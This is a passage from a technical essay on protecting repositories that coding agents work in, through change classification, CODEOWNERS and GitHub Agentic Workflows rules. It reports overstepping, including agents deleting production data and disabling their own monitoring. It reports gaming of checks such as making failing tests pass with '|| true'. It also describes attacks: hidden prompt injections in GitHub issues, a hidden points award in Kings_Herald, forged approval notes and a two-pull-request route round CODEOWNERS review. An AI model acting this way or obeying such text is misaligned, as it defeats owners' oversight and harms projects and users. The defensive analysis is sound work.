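Attacks were therefore rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but many were well targeted. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues, and 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine attacks, the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields and so had evidently read the project's configuration. Nineteen attacks sought secrets such as access tokens. Sixteen tried to make the agent do work for the attacker, including one in a small game project called Kings_Herald, which is discussed in the next section. The other eight tried to dictate the agent's verdict on an issue.

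The study gives good reasons to check accounts instead of wording. Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed text from owners and review tools, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms, many from people discussing attacks or testing defenses. The stronger of their two models labeled 1,019 of the items that reached manual review as attacks, but only 32 were. Account age would not have helped either, since the median attacker's account was 2.8 years old.

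The author's standing was more informative. Twenty-nine attacks came from accounts with no association with the project. But thirteen came from the repository's owner, and eleven of these were identical bait issues that one person had filed in their own repositories to exploit the agents of anyone who came to help. An owner has authority over the repository's code, but not over a visiting contributor's agent, which still answers to the contributor.

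The person the platform lists as posting something may also not be the person who wrote it. GitHub copies a project's templates, including any hidden notes, into each new issue and pull request. Of the 13,141 items that the two models had flagged, 7,890 contained only template text, which GitHub showed under the name of whoever had filled in the form. If Ana's template contained a hidden note to agents, the note would appear in Cleo's issues as though Cleo had written it. An agent can detect this by comparing the text with the template.

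Closing an issue doesn't remove its text. On November 10, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, so an agent that looks through old issues could still read them.

These figures are minimums. Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, but attackers can also use visible text. Their archive, which was their only source for comments, had captured only a small share of GitHub's activity by August 2026.

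### Approvals that anyone can type

The largest group of findings creates a problem for step 3, the search for an owner's approval. Projects increasingly use hidden notes to leave messages for their own agents. Between June and September, the rate of such notes in new issues and pull requests rose about fivefold, and the number of projects using them rose from 11 to 69. Insiders wrote nearly all of them. Most are harmless bookkeeping, but 47 notes in 10 projects recorded an approval or a bypassed check, or marked a change as ready to merge.

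Anyone who can comment can type the same note. Suppose Ana's agents recorded Ben's approvals this way and went ahead whenever they found one. Cleo or an attacker could copy the format from an old issue and forge Ben's approval for a change to the login code. The forged note would look identical to a real one, and Ben would not see either on the displayed page.

Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the 10 projects' software checks who wrote a note, so we can't tell from their study how many would accept a forgery. They also found no attack that copied a project's real format. One came close in a Microsoft repository, where an outsider made up a note that looked internal and told the sorting agent to let the issue through. The danger is plausible and easy to prevent, so it seems worth dealing with before anyone exploits it.

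They advise accepting such a note only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status. On GitHub, triagers can apply labels too, so the agent would still need to look up who applied one. They also advise against deleting all hidden text, since projects rely on much of it. An operator can delete hidden text from outsiders and keep what the project's members and bots write.

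### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo also tested whether the 43 attacks would have worked. They gave each one to five models, along with a short description of the attacked agent's job and four simulated tools that recorded the model's requests without carrying them out. They ran each model on every attack twice, once in full and once without the hidden comments, for a total of 430 runs.

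OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks, one only in part. The larger gpt-5.6-terra complied with none, and neither did Anthropic's claude-haiku-5-5, claude-sonnet-5-5 or claude-opus-5-5. After the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model carried out any of the attackers' requests.

Seven of the eight successes were against agents that sort issues. Attacks that dictated a false verdict worked best; gpt-5.6-luna complied with four of the eight attacks of this kind, compared with four of the 19 that tried to obtain secrets. Operators have a reason to use a small, cheap model for a job that runs on every new issue, so the most vulnerable model in the test is also a likely choice. If other software treats the model's verdict as permission to go ahead, a successful attack can pass a stranger's request to an agent with much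 greater powers.

The experiment only roughly approximated real use because each model gave one response per run, the tools were simulated, and the instructions were simpler than those of the projects under attack. It also tested only hostile text, so it does not show how the same models would treat an honest request from someone like Cleo.

Resisting the attack often meant giving no answer at all. Opus returned none in 22 of its 43 runs on the full text, and Sonnet returned none in 16. With the hidden comments removed, Opus still gave no answer in six runs and Sonnet in four, apparently because of something in the visible text. In a real project, a person would have to handle those issues. Sonnet also pointed out the attack in 24 runs, often while completing the legitimate task, which is more useful to a maintainer than no answer.

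## Sorting changes by what they can affect

Once an agent knows who made a request and whether an owner has adopted it, the agent has to decide whether the change needs an owner's authorization. The change's size is a poor guide. Rewording every message in `src/checkout.ts` could take hundreds of lines and put nothing at risk, while changing one number in `src/auth/session.ts` could make every customer's account less secure.

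A change is protected if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Does it alter who can do what?
2. Does it bring in code from outside the project?
3. Does it run before anyone reviews it?
4. Does it weaken a check?
5. Does it change the agent's own instructions?
6. Does it favor the requester over other users?
7. Is it hard to undo?

If every answer is no, the change is ordinary, and the agent may prepare it for normal review no matter who asked for it. A protected change may still be a good idea, but an owner needs to decide on it.

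Owners should write these questions down, because models are bad at guessing limits that nobody has stated. Some coding agents have an automatic approval mode, in which a second model (a permission checker) decides whether each action falls within the user's request. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions the benchmark classed as out of scope, and stronger models did not reliably do better.

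In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of its tools. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files but did not mention that other people's files were off limits. When the researchers stated the scope in each request, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. These statements contained the same rules the researchers used to grade the actions, so the results apply to complete instructions, which few owners will write.

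The agent should apply the questions to its draft as well as to the request. In GitHub's *The cost of saying yes has changed*, the engineer Dalia Abuadas recommends using an agent's first patch to find out what a request involves. Her example is a request to show on a settings page when a user was last active. If the patch is four lines long and has a passing test, the team can ship it. If it touches the code that checks logins, the request was larger than it seemed. The agent should find this out from a local draft before pushing anything, since a push may start CI.

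### Access, outside code and automation

An owner's other decisions about a system depend on its access rules. If the wrong person can log in as an administrator, it hardly matters how carefully Ana reviewed the checkout page. Abuadas says that a change to authorization is never minor, however clean the code.

The question about who can do what should cover only the rules that grant or refuse access, such as logins, roles, session lengths and keys. If it covered every change that lets people do something new, it would include most new features. Even a tiny edit can change these access rules. Changing a 1 to a 30 in `session.ts` could keep customers logged in for 30 days instead of one, which would give anyone who found a customer's unlocked laptop that much longer to order with it. Deleting Ben's line from `CODEOWNERS` would also change who can do what, because GitHub would stop asking for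 his approval of changes to the login code, although customers would not be affected.

An owner needs to decide whether to add outside code because most of it doesn't appear in the change a reviewer sees. A new library appears as one line in `package.json`, but it may contain thousands of lines and depend on other libraries. All of them run with the same access to the shop's data as Ana's own code. Ana is unlikely to read them either, but she can decide whether to trust the people who publish them.

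Adding one character to `package.json` can change which versions of a dependency a project accepts. In npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, `2.4.1` means exactly that version, while `^2.4.1` means any version from 2.4.1 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. Adding the caret therefore allows releases that don't exist yet. Many projects keep a lockfile, which records the exact versions in use, so the caret may have no effect until someone updates that file.

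Agents often change a project's dependencies. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar et al., 2026) draws on 117,062 dependency changes from pull requests by agents and people in 2,807 popular repositories. About 53,000 came from agents, and 45% of those added a library. The data do not show how many of the additions were necessary.

The question of whether code runs before review matters because a reviewer can't prevent harm that has already happened. The answer depends on what the code can reach while it runs. A literal reading would make every change protected, since CI usually tests proposed code before anyone reads it. The answer is yes for workflow files, build scripts and installation scripts, because they determine what CI runs and with which permissions. For example, changing `contents: read` to `contents: write` in `.github/workflows/test.yml` lets the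 workflow alter the repository. If CI runs on the agent's branch without approval, the new permission takes effect before a reviewer has seen it.

For an ordinary source file, the answer depends on Ana's settings. If CI gives the agent's branches access to secrets, even an edit to the checkout page could expose them. Ana should then change the settings, because approving every edit in advance would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

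### Checks and instructions

Owners use tests, required reviews, logs and alerts to catch mistakes in every other change, including the agent's. An agent facing a failing test can repair the code or relax the test, and the pull request shows a green mark either way. Adding `|| true` to the end of a test command makes CI report success even when tests fail. In October 2026 OpenAI reported incidents in which agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Adding a test or making one stricter does not weaken a check, so the agent can do that at anyone's request.

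If a pull request changes the workflow that tests it, a passing result is not independent evidence that the code works. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied how projects handle pull requests that change application code together with deployment files, such as CI workflows and server configurations. From the AIDev and MOSAIC-3M datasets, they took 26,999 merged pull requests created in June or July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars. Six coding agents wrote about 24,400 of them, and people wrote the rest. Software sorted the changed files by path.

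About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests in each dataset changed both kinds of file, compared with 3.3% of those by people. Most of these combined changes involved CI. In AIDev, 47% of the combined changes included only one deployment file.

Larger pull requests take longer to merge anyway, so Soualhi and Suleiman paired each combined change with an application-only change that was made by the same agent and changed a similar number of application files. The paired changes also had to match in programming language ecosystem, part of the codebase changed and whether they touched tests. This left 687 pairs from AIDev and 80 from MOSAIC-3M.

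| Matched pull requests by agents | AIDev | MOSAIC-3M |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to merge, application code only | 3.5 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Median time to merge, combined change | 16.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Merged with no outside review or comment, application code only | 47.2% | 42.5% |
| Merged with no outside review or comment, combined change | 43.1% | 56.2% |

Combined changes took longer to merge in AIDev, but the difference in MOSAIC-3M was not statistically significant. In both datasets, roughly half of agents' combined changes merged without a review or comment from anyone but the author, typically within about half an hour. Only 19% of similar combined changes by people merged without such feedback. Among contributors with no formal association with the project, 64% of agent-made pull requests got an outside review, compared with 83% of those made by people.

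A maintainer may have read the code and merged it without commenting, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read it. The study also left out rejected pull requests, and today's agents are much more capable than those of mid-2025. Still, the study gives owners a reason not to rely on ordinary review to catch a workflow edit in a pull request about something else.

An edit to the agent's own instructions can affect every later task. Many projects keep these instructions in the repository, in files with names like `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. If Cleo persuaded the agent to write there that it may update libraries without asking, she would in effect have given it standing permission to do so. Such a request can seem as harmless as a spelling correction because these files look like documentation. Other files can have a similar effect. In one project's README, the introductory page that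 visitors' agents often read, Nakibly and Babo found hidden instructions for any coding agent to download and run a long training process without asking its user for confirmation. The agent should therefore judge a documentation edit by who will read it and act on it.

### The hidden favor in Kings_Herald

Most people who request a change expect to benefit from it, so benefit alone can't make a change protected. Protection depends on whether the code would treat someone else in the same position the same way. If Cleo asks for larger text because she has poor eyesight, every customer can use it. A discount tied to her account would benefit only her, and Ana decides who gets discounts. The agent should also check for rules that name nobody but fit one person, such as free delivery for anyone who registered on the day Cleo did.

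One of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found was a request for this kind of favor. It targeted Kings_Herald, a small game bot on Discord. When users ask for features, the bot files their requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. In September 2026 the bot filed a request for a new command. The requester had added, in text that GitHub does not display, that the command should give them a million points whenever anyone used it. They also told the agent to hide this from reviewers and suggested a way to disguise their name in the code.

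An agent could fulfill the whole request by editing ordinary source files. The request needed no new permission, library or workflow, so a list of protected paths would not have caught it. Checking the account that filed the issue would not have helped much either, because the bot had filed it for a Discord user.

The award is protected under two of the seven questions, because it favors the requester over the other players and hiding it would weaken the review. The command is ordinary, so the agent could build it without the award. If the user had openly asked for a million points, the award would still have been protected, though the owner might have agreed to it as a prize. Whenever a user asks an agent to hide part of a change from reviewers, the agent should take the request to an owner, even if the hidden part looks trivial.

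Nakibly and Babo do not report what the project's own agent did with the issue. None of the five models in their replay carried out the hidden request, but the replay allowed too few steps to build a command.

### Changes that are hard to undo

A repository keeps earlier versions of its code, so Ana can reverse a bad edit to the checkout message in a minute. Restoring the old code does not restore data that the new code has deleted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites two such losses: an agent on the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026, along with the backup stored on the same volume. If a mistake in a change couldn't be reversed, an owner should decide beforehand whether to make the change.

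Database migrations, the scripts that change a database's structure, vary in what they can affect. Adding an optional column leaves the existing data alone. Removing a column destroys its data, and reversing the script restores only an empty column. Renaming a column keeps the data but breaks any program that still uses the old name. A reasonable default is to treat a migration as ordinary if it only adds something optional, and as protected otherwise. Some owners will want to approve every migration, because even an addition can lock a large table while customers are trying to pay.

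A public interface is the part of a program that other people's software relies on. Suppose an accounting service reads each order's total from the shop. Adding a field to that data is usually safe, but renaming the total or switching it from dollars to cents can break the accounts of people neither Ana nor the agent knows about. Changing it back may break the accounts again if those people have already adapted. Removing or redefining anything in a public interface is therefore protected, even if the shop's tests still pass.

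Changing how long data is retained can cause harm whether the period becomes shorter or longer. If the shop keeps old orders for seven years and an edit reduces this to one, the next scheduled cleanup deletes six years of records. If an edit lengthens the period, the shop may hold personal data for longer than it promised its customers or than the law allows. Abuadas lists data retention with authorization among the changes that are hard to take responsibility for, even when they are easy to write.

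Deleting a test can weaken a check, but there is often a good reason to do it. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. An agent that removes an unused function should also remove its tests, but deleting a test whose code still exists is a protected change.

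The evidence doesn't suggest that agents are especially quick to delete tests. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository, and after adjusting for size, pull requests with signs of an agent's involvement had 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests than the others. The study does not show whether the deletions were justified, and it includes only changes that someone accepted.

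Many projects have too few tests to lose any. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents and found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27% in Python. In nearly two-thirds of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines. An agent can also weaken a test without deleting it, by making the expected result less strict. When a bug fix requires a new expected result, as the tax fix might, the agent should explain in the pull request why the old one was wrong.

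### Cleo's five requests

Applied to Cleo's issues, the questions give these results:

| Request | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a checkout message | Ordinary | It changes only the wording, and Ana can easily reverse it |
| Fix the rounding of tax | Ordinary | It makes the shop follow its existing rule, for every customer alike |
| Keep users logged in for 30 days | Protected | It changes how long a login gives access to an account |
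| Replace the date library | Protected | It brings in outside code that a reviewer won't see |
| Skip a flaky test in CI | Protected | It weakens a check and edits a file that controls CI |

The two ordinary requests could become protected if their details changed. For example, if the checkout message stated the shop's refund terms, rewording it might change what the shop owes its customers, so the agent should ask Ana first.

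The tax request is more debatable. Abuadas lists billing among the matters that can justify a firm no even when the code is trivial, and by that standard Ana should decide on any change to a total. But the shop has already decided how to calculate tax, and the agent would only be correcting code that doesn't follow that rule. Customers will also keep paying the wrong amount until someone fixes the error. The fix is ordinary if the agent can confirm the intended rule. Otherwise it should ask Ana.

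The agent can also offer Cleo something close to her fifth request. A flaky test often has a cause the agent can fix, such as a time limit too short for a slow machine. Making the test reliable is an ordinary change, provided the test still checks the same behavior. This would probably suit Cleo just as well, and the shop would keep its test.

### A security patch on which owners differ

Suppose someone discloses a security flaw in the date library, its maintainers release a fixed version, and Cleo asks the shop to install it. The new version is outside code, so the change is protected under the second question. Some owners would still want the agent to treat it as ordinary, because they already trust the library's publisher, the edit changes only one version number, and attackers can read about the flaw while the request waits. Many projects already use simpler bots to propose such updates.

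Other owners would want to approve a security update first. An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account can release malicious code as a security patch, and even an honest release can break something. The fix may also require a new major version, which often works differently. In Singla and colleagues' study, 37% of the vulnerable versions that agents chose could be fixed only by moving to a new major version, compared with 13% of those that people chose.

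The library versions that agents choose give some support to the cautious owners. When agents added or updated a library, they picked a version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. A corrected version was already available in 87% of the agents' cases. Overall, the agents' dependency changes introduced 924 vulnerabilities and fixed 826, while people's introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The agents and the people may have been working on different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

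An owner can settle much of this with a rule that ordinary software enforces. *YUL* (2026) describes a system that checks each library an agent wants to use against the public registry and blocks outdated versions. In 39 of the 42 cases where Claude Opus had chosen an outdated version, the system led it to the latest one. The latest version isn't always the safest, because people have had the least time to find problems in it. Ana might prefer to let the agent install a version named in a published security notice, as long as it is a minor update to a library she already uses and the tests pass. Without such a rule, the agent should treat the patch as protected and ask her at once, with a link to the notice.

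### Changes the agent chooses for itself

So far the request has included the protected change, but an agent can also choose one itself to fulfill an ordinary request. Suppose Cleo reports that delivery dates appear a day late, and the agent traces this to a bug in the date library that a newer version fixes. Cleo asked only for correct dates, and upgrading the library was the agent's idea. The upgrade still needs an owner's authorization, because it brings in outside code just as it would if she had asked for it.

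The agent often has more freedom in this situation. Only an owner can approve Cleo's request for a new library, but if she asks for correct dates, a few lines in the shop's own code may be enough. If that repair is sound, the agent can make it and mention the upgrade to Ana. A rule like this could push agents toward clumsy workarounds, such as copying part of the library into the shop, which would leave Ana with worse code than the upgrade would. If the only ordinary solution is bad, the agent should explain both options and let Ana choose.

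Qu and colleagues measured how often agents take steps that nobody requested. They ran four coding agents about 7,500 times on 500 harmless tasks in simulated projects. In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy a directory. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted every file, including the only copy of the live system's credentials.

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI went beyond their tasks in 5% to 28% of runs, depending on the agent and the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for the same Sonnet model ranged from 1% to 28% across agents, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt careless agents, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

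On matched tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request left out the limits and in none when it included them. Yang and colleagues found much the same with newer models. When every request included its scope, none of their three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Owners who write down the limits still need to see what the agent added on its own initiative. The agent can make this easy by listing in the pull request every file it changed and marking the changes the requester did not ask for.

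## Marking protected files in the repository

Ordinary software can tell which files a change touches, but it can't easily work out what the change will affect. Many protected changes occur in predictable places, such as `package.json` or the login code, so an owner can list those places and have GitHub enforce the list. A CODEOWNERS file lists who must approve changes to particular files. The protected-files rule in GitHub's Agentic Workflows limits which files an agent may change in a pull request.

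### How GitHub reads CODEOWNERS

Each line of a CODEOWNERS file contains a path pattern and the people or teams who own the matching files. When someone opens a pull request, GitHub asks the owners of the changed files for a review. GitHub looks for the file in `.github/`, then in the repository's root directory, then in `docs/`, and uses the first one it finds, according to its *About code owners*.

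Ana's current file is in the root directory and has a single line, which makes Ben the owner of `src/auth/`. She could replace it with a fuller version in `.github/`:

```
/src/auth/      @ben @ana
/package.json   @ana
/AGENTS.md      @ana
/.github/       @ana
```

The opening slash means the path starts at the root directory. The closing slash covers everything in the directory, including its subdirectories, whereas `/src/auth/*` would cover only the files directly inside it. Matching is case-sensitive, so `/Src/auth/` would match nothing. No line matches `src/checkout.ts`, so anyone with write access can approve a change to it.

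If several patterns match a file, only the last one counts. Suppose Ana added `/src/ @ana` at the bottom to cover the rest of the source code. That line would also match the login code, so Ben would no longer own it. She should put general patterns at the top and specific ones below them. If a pattern has several owners, they must all be listed on one line, because a second line with the same pattern would replace the first.

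When a line names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. Ana has added herself to Ben's line so that login changes can go ahead while he is away, but she can also now approve them without him.

On its own, a CODEOWNERS file only triggers review requests, so someone with write access could merge a login change before a code owner reviews it. To prevent this, an admin has to turn on "Require review from Code Owners" for the main branch. GitHub doesn't send review requests to code owners for draft pull requests, and Agentic Workflows opens drafts by default, so Ben may get no request until someone marks the agent's pull request as ready.

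A mistake in the file can remove protection without anyone noticing. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if a name is misspelled or the person lacks write access. It highlights these errors when someone views the file on the site and reports them through its API, so a CI job can check for them.

GitLab uses the same kind of file for merge requests (its name for pull requests) but connects the file to its own approval rules, according to tenthirtyam's *codeowners automating code review ownership* (2026).

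### Two pull requests

Suppose Ana has turned on the code owner rule, and the agent submits Cleo's 30-day login without asking anyone. Its pull request changes the login period in `src/auth/session.ts` and adds a sentence about it to the checkout page. `session.ts` matches Ben's line, so GitHub requests reviews from him and Ana. The checkout page has no code owner, but the whole pull request still can't merge until Ben or Ana approves the login code.

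If the agent submits a pull request that makes the same login change and also deletes Ben's line from CODEOWNERS, the deletion doesn't change who must approve that pull request. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the base branch (the branch the pull request would change), where Ben's line is still present. The login change still needs approval from Ben or Ana, and the edit to `.github/CODEOWNERS` needs approval from Ana.

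If CODEOWNERS itself had no owner, the agent could avoid Ben's review with two pull requests. The first would delete his line from the file, and anyone with write access could approve it. Once that merged, the base branch would have no owner for `src/auth/`, so the second could change the login period without a code owner's review. GitHub therefore advises projects to name an owner for the file or for the whole `.github/` directory.

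Ana has another reason to keep the CODEOWNERS file in `.github/`. If it stayed in the root directory and nobody owned `.github/`, someone could add a second one there. GitHub would find the new file first and ignore the old one.

An edit to CODEOWNERS can also remove protection without deleting anything. Adding a line at the bottom that contains only `/src/auth/session.ts` would leave that file without an owner, because the last matching line applies even if it lists no owner. When Ana reviews such an edit, she should check which matching line now comes last for each important file.

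Each branch has its own copy of CODEOWNERS, so an old release branch may have an outdated one. This matters if an agent can choose which branch its pull requests target. In Agentic Workflows, an agent can target only branches that the workflow's author has allowed.

### What Agentic Workflows protects by default

To create an agentic workflow, a user describes a task in ordinary language, and GitHub turns the description into a standard CI workflow. GitHub (2026) released the system as a public preview in June and has since made it generally available.

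As GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains, a code change goes through these steps:

1. The agent edits files in its own copy of the repository and asks for a pull request. It has permission only to read the real repository.
2. The system exports the agent's edits as a patch, a file that records every changed line.
3. Ordinary software checks the patch against the workflow's rules, including protected-files.
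4. If the patch passes, a separate job with write permission applies it to a new branch and opens the pull request.

The software performs the check without the model, using only the file's path. A stranger might get the model to treat an edit to `package.json` as harmless and write a convincing explanation in the pull request, but neither would change the result. GitHub's *Under the hood* says the company designed the system on the assumption that an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't".

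The default list covers these files:

| Kind of file | Examples | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency manifests and lockfiles | `package.json`, `go.mod`, `requirements.txt`, `pom.xml` | Anywhere in the repository |
| Agent instructions | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/`, `.codex/` | Depends on which agent the workflow uses |
| Governance files | `CODEOWNERS`, `DESIGN.md` | Anywhere in the repository |
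| Common documentation | `README.md`, `CONTRIBUTING.md`, `CHANGELOG.md`, `SECURITY.md` | Top level |
| Configuration directories | `.github/`, `.husky/`, any other directory whose name starts with a dot | Top level |

The rule about dots also covers directories that don't exist yet, so nobody has to update the list when a new tool adds one.

The workflow's author chooses what happens when a patch touches a protected file:

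- `blocked`, the default as of May 2026, makes the submission fail with an error.
- `fallback-to-issue` opens an issue with a warning and instructions, so that a person can apply or reject the changes by hand.
- `allowed` lifts the restriction.

By November 2026 GitHub had added `request-review`, which holds back any automatic merge and requests an independent review. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that successfully requesting a review doesn't prove that the repository's rules require a person's approval, so Ana would still need the branch rule.

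For requests like Cleo's, `fallback-to-issue` is usually better than `blocked`. When a submission fails, the system also cancels the agent's remaining non-code outputs, which could include a reply to Cleo. Opening an issue keeps the agent's work and leaves the decision to an owner.

The rule applies to the whole patch, so if the agent fixes the tax rounding and upgrades a library in the same patch, the library upgrade holds up the tax fix. The agent should submit ordinary and protected changes separately. By default it can open only one pull request per run, so Ana would have to raise that limit.

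The check also comes after the agent has finished, so the agent can't try another approach in the same run. Ana should therefore put the same limits in the agent's instructions. The software enforces them either way, but an agent given the limits in advance can look for a fix within them.

### Limiting an agent to certain files

The default list does not include `src/auth/`, so with the defaults alone, the agent could submit a pull request that changes `session.ts`. The protected-files setting lets an author exempt files from the list, but not add files to it.

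Ana can prevent this with `allowed-files`, a list of the only files the agent may change. If a patch touches any other file, the system refuses it, even if that file is ordinary source code. She might use these settings:

```
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files:
      - src/*.ts
      - tests/**
      - package.json
      - package-lock.json
    protected-files: fallback-to-issue
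```

In these patterns, a single asterisk doesn't match files in subdirectories, so `src/*.ts` includes `src/checkout.ts` but not `src/auth/session.ts`. The double asterisk includes everything under `tests/`.

A patch has to pass both the allowed-list and protected-files checks, so putting `package.json` on the allowed list does not exempt it from protected-files. If `package.json` were not on the allowed list, the system would refuse any patch that changes it outright. Because it is on the list, only protected-files blocks the patch, and that check turns the change into an issue for Ana.

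Two settings have similar names but nearly opposite effects. An `exclude` entry under `protected-files` lets the agent submit changes to a file that the default list would protect. The `excluded-files` setting removes a file's changes from the patch before either check, so they never reach the pull request. This is useful for generated files, but it can leave the pull request incomplete if the rest of the code depends on the removed changes.

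With Ana's settings and her CODEOWNERS file, Cleo's five requests would have these results:

| Request | Main file | Required code owner | What happens to the agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a checkout message | `src/checkout.ts` | None | Becomes a pull request |
| Fix the rounding of tax | `src/checkout.ts` | None | Becomes a pull request |
| Keep users logged in for 30 days | `src/auth/session.ts` | Ben or Ana | Refused |
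| Replace the date library | `package.json` | Ana | Becomes an issue for review |
| Skip a flaky test in CI | `.github/workflows/test.yml` | Ana | Refused |

These results match the earlier sorting of the five requests by what they can affect, but only because each change is in the file where an owner would expect it.

### Approving a change and submitting one

CODEOWNERS applies to everyone's pull requests, including those that people write themselves, and takes effect when someone tries to merge. Protected-files takes effect before a pull request exists, but it applies only to the workflow that uses it, so it doesn't restrict Ben or an agent that Ana runs through another system.

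CI may run an edited workflow file before anyone reviews it. CODEOWNERS can only stop a harmful edit from merging, but protected-files can stop the agent from submitting it. Ana also needs CODEOWNERS because it covers the people and agents that the workflow's rules don't apply to.

Neither rule depends on who filed the issue. If Ana asks the agent to replace the date library, her patch gets the same treatment as Cleo's. This is inconvenient for Ana, but it means the rules still work when the agent mistakes Cleo for her. An owner who asks for a protected change can apply the patch from the issue herself.

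The filter mentioned earlier, which GitHub calls integrity filtering, hides outsiders' issues from agents in public repositories. It does consider who wrote an issue, but it controls only what the agent can read. In private repositories, GitHub sets no minimum level of trust by default. According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, a workflow's author can also let maintainers lift the filter for an issue by reacting to it. If Ana then gave Cleo's issue a thumbs-up or a heart, the agent could read it.

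A thumbs-up is weak evidence that Ana wants the change, since people also use it to be polite. It doesn't change either list of files. The agent could read the login issue, but the system would still refuse a patch that touched `session.ts`.

### Where path lists go wrong

A list of paths can miss a protected change in an ordinary source file. Suppose the shop also has `src/orders.ts`, which shows customers their past orders after checking that each order belongs to the logged-in customer. If the agent removed that check while tidying the page, anyone could read other people's orders by changing the number in the web address. The file has no code owner, and `src/*.ts` allows the agent to edit it, so neither list would block the change.

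Edits to different files can often have the same effect. The lists stop the agent from skipping the flaky test by editing `test.yml`, but it could mark the test as skipped in the test file, which Ana's settings allow. CI would then report success without running the test. She could take `tests/**` off the allowed list, but then the agent couldn't add a test for the tax fix.

Even a long default list misses some files that need protection. In May 2026, GitHub's table of protected manifests covered JavaScript, Go, Python, Java and several other languages, but not `Cargo.toml`, the file that lists a Rust project's dependencies. A default list also can't include a script that only one project uses. If `test.yml` runs `scripts/test.sh`, editing that script changes what CI does, just as editing the workflow would.

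The opposite error is common too, because most of the listed files also have harmless uses. If Cleo points out a spelling mistake in `README.md`, the default rule treats the correction as a protected change. GitHub protects the README because agents often read it as background, but nearly all spelling corrections have nothing to do with agents.

Changelogs cause more trouble, because many maintainers want an entry in `CHANGELOG.md` with every fix. If an agent follows this custom, one line of documentation would hold up its ordinary tax fix. The rule also matches manifest names anywhere in the repository, so it blocks edits to a `package.json` that exists only as sample data for a test.

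Owners can reduce both kinds of error. To catch more changes to access, Ana could move the order check into a file in `src/auth/` that the orders page calls. An edit to the check would then need a code owner's approval, although the agent could still remove the call from `src/orders.ts`. To let harmless edits through, she could add `README.md` and `CHANGELOG.md` to the allowed list, exempt both from protected-files, and name herself as the README's code owner. The agent could then submit Cleo's spelling correction as a pull request, and Ana would see the new wording before it merged.

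### Why keep a list that makes mistakes

The best reason to use path lists is that the same patch always gets the same result. Ana can read the rules, test them with a sample patch and know that no argument in an issue will change the outcome. If a model is used instead, a stranger who gets an unwelcome answer can reword the request and may get a different one.

I think this is enough reason to keep a list, but the list guarantees less than it may seem to. Ana can be sure that the agent won't submit a change to `src/auth/`, but a change to another file could still affect how logins work. Anyone can read the rules in a public repository, so a person who wants to avoid Ben's review can ask for a change in a file Ben doesn't own. The hidden favor in Kings_Herald needed only ordinary source files.

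A model can read the changed lines and assess their effect. It could detect that `src/orders.ts` no longer checks who owns an order, or that a README edit tells agents to skip a safety step. Agentic Workflows already includes a check of this kind. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, after the agent finishes, a second AI job reads the patch along with the workflow's instructions. If the job reports prompt injection, leaked secrets or malicious code, or if the check itself breaks down, the system submits nothing.

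None of these three categories clearly covers the 30-day login, which Cleo requested honestly and many shops would accept. The workflow's author can add instructions, and one of GitHub's examples tells the model to look for ways around authentication. Ana could ask the model to report any change to who can view an order, how long a login lasts or who gets a discount. But stopping the whole run would be a harsh response to a request like Cleo's. GitHub's November documentation mentions a milder result, "caution", which holds back automatic merging and requires an independent review. That suits a change that may be fine but needs an owner's decision.

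The checking model can flag legitimate changes and miss prohibited ones. GitHub's advice on false alarms includes refining the instructions and explaining legitimate patterns to the model. Missed changes are more worrying because the permission checkers Yang and colleagues tested approved some out-of-scope actions even when given the scope in writing. The model also reads text that a stranger may have influenced, such as a code comment claiming that Ben approved the change. By default, it runs on the same AI engine as the agent, so it may miss the same problems.

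GitHub acknowledges in its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) that an agent can still produce output that looks legitimate and stays within its limits but is wrong for the situation. It suggests remedies including monitoring and periodic review.

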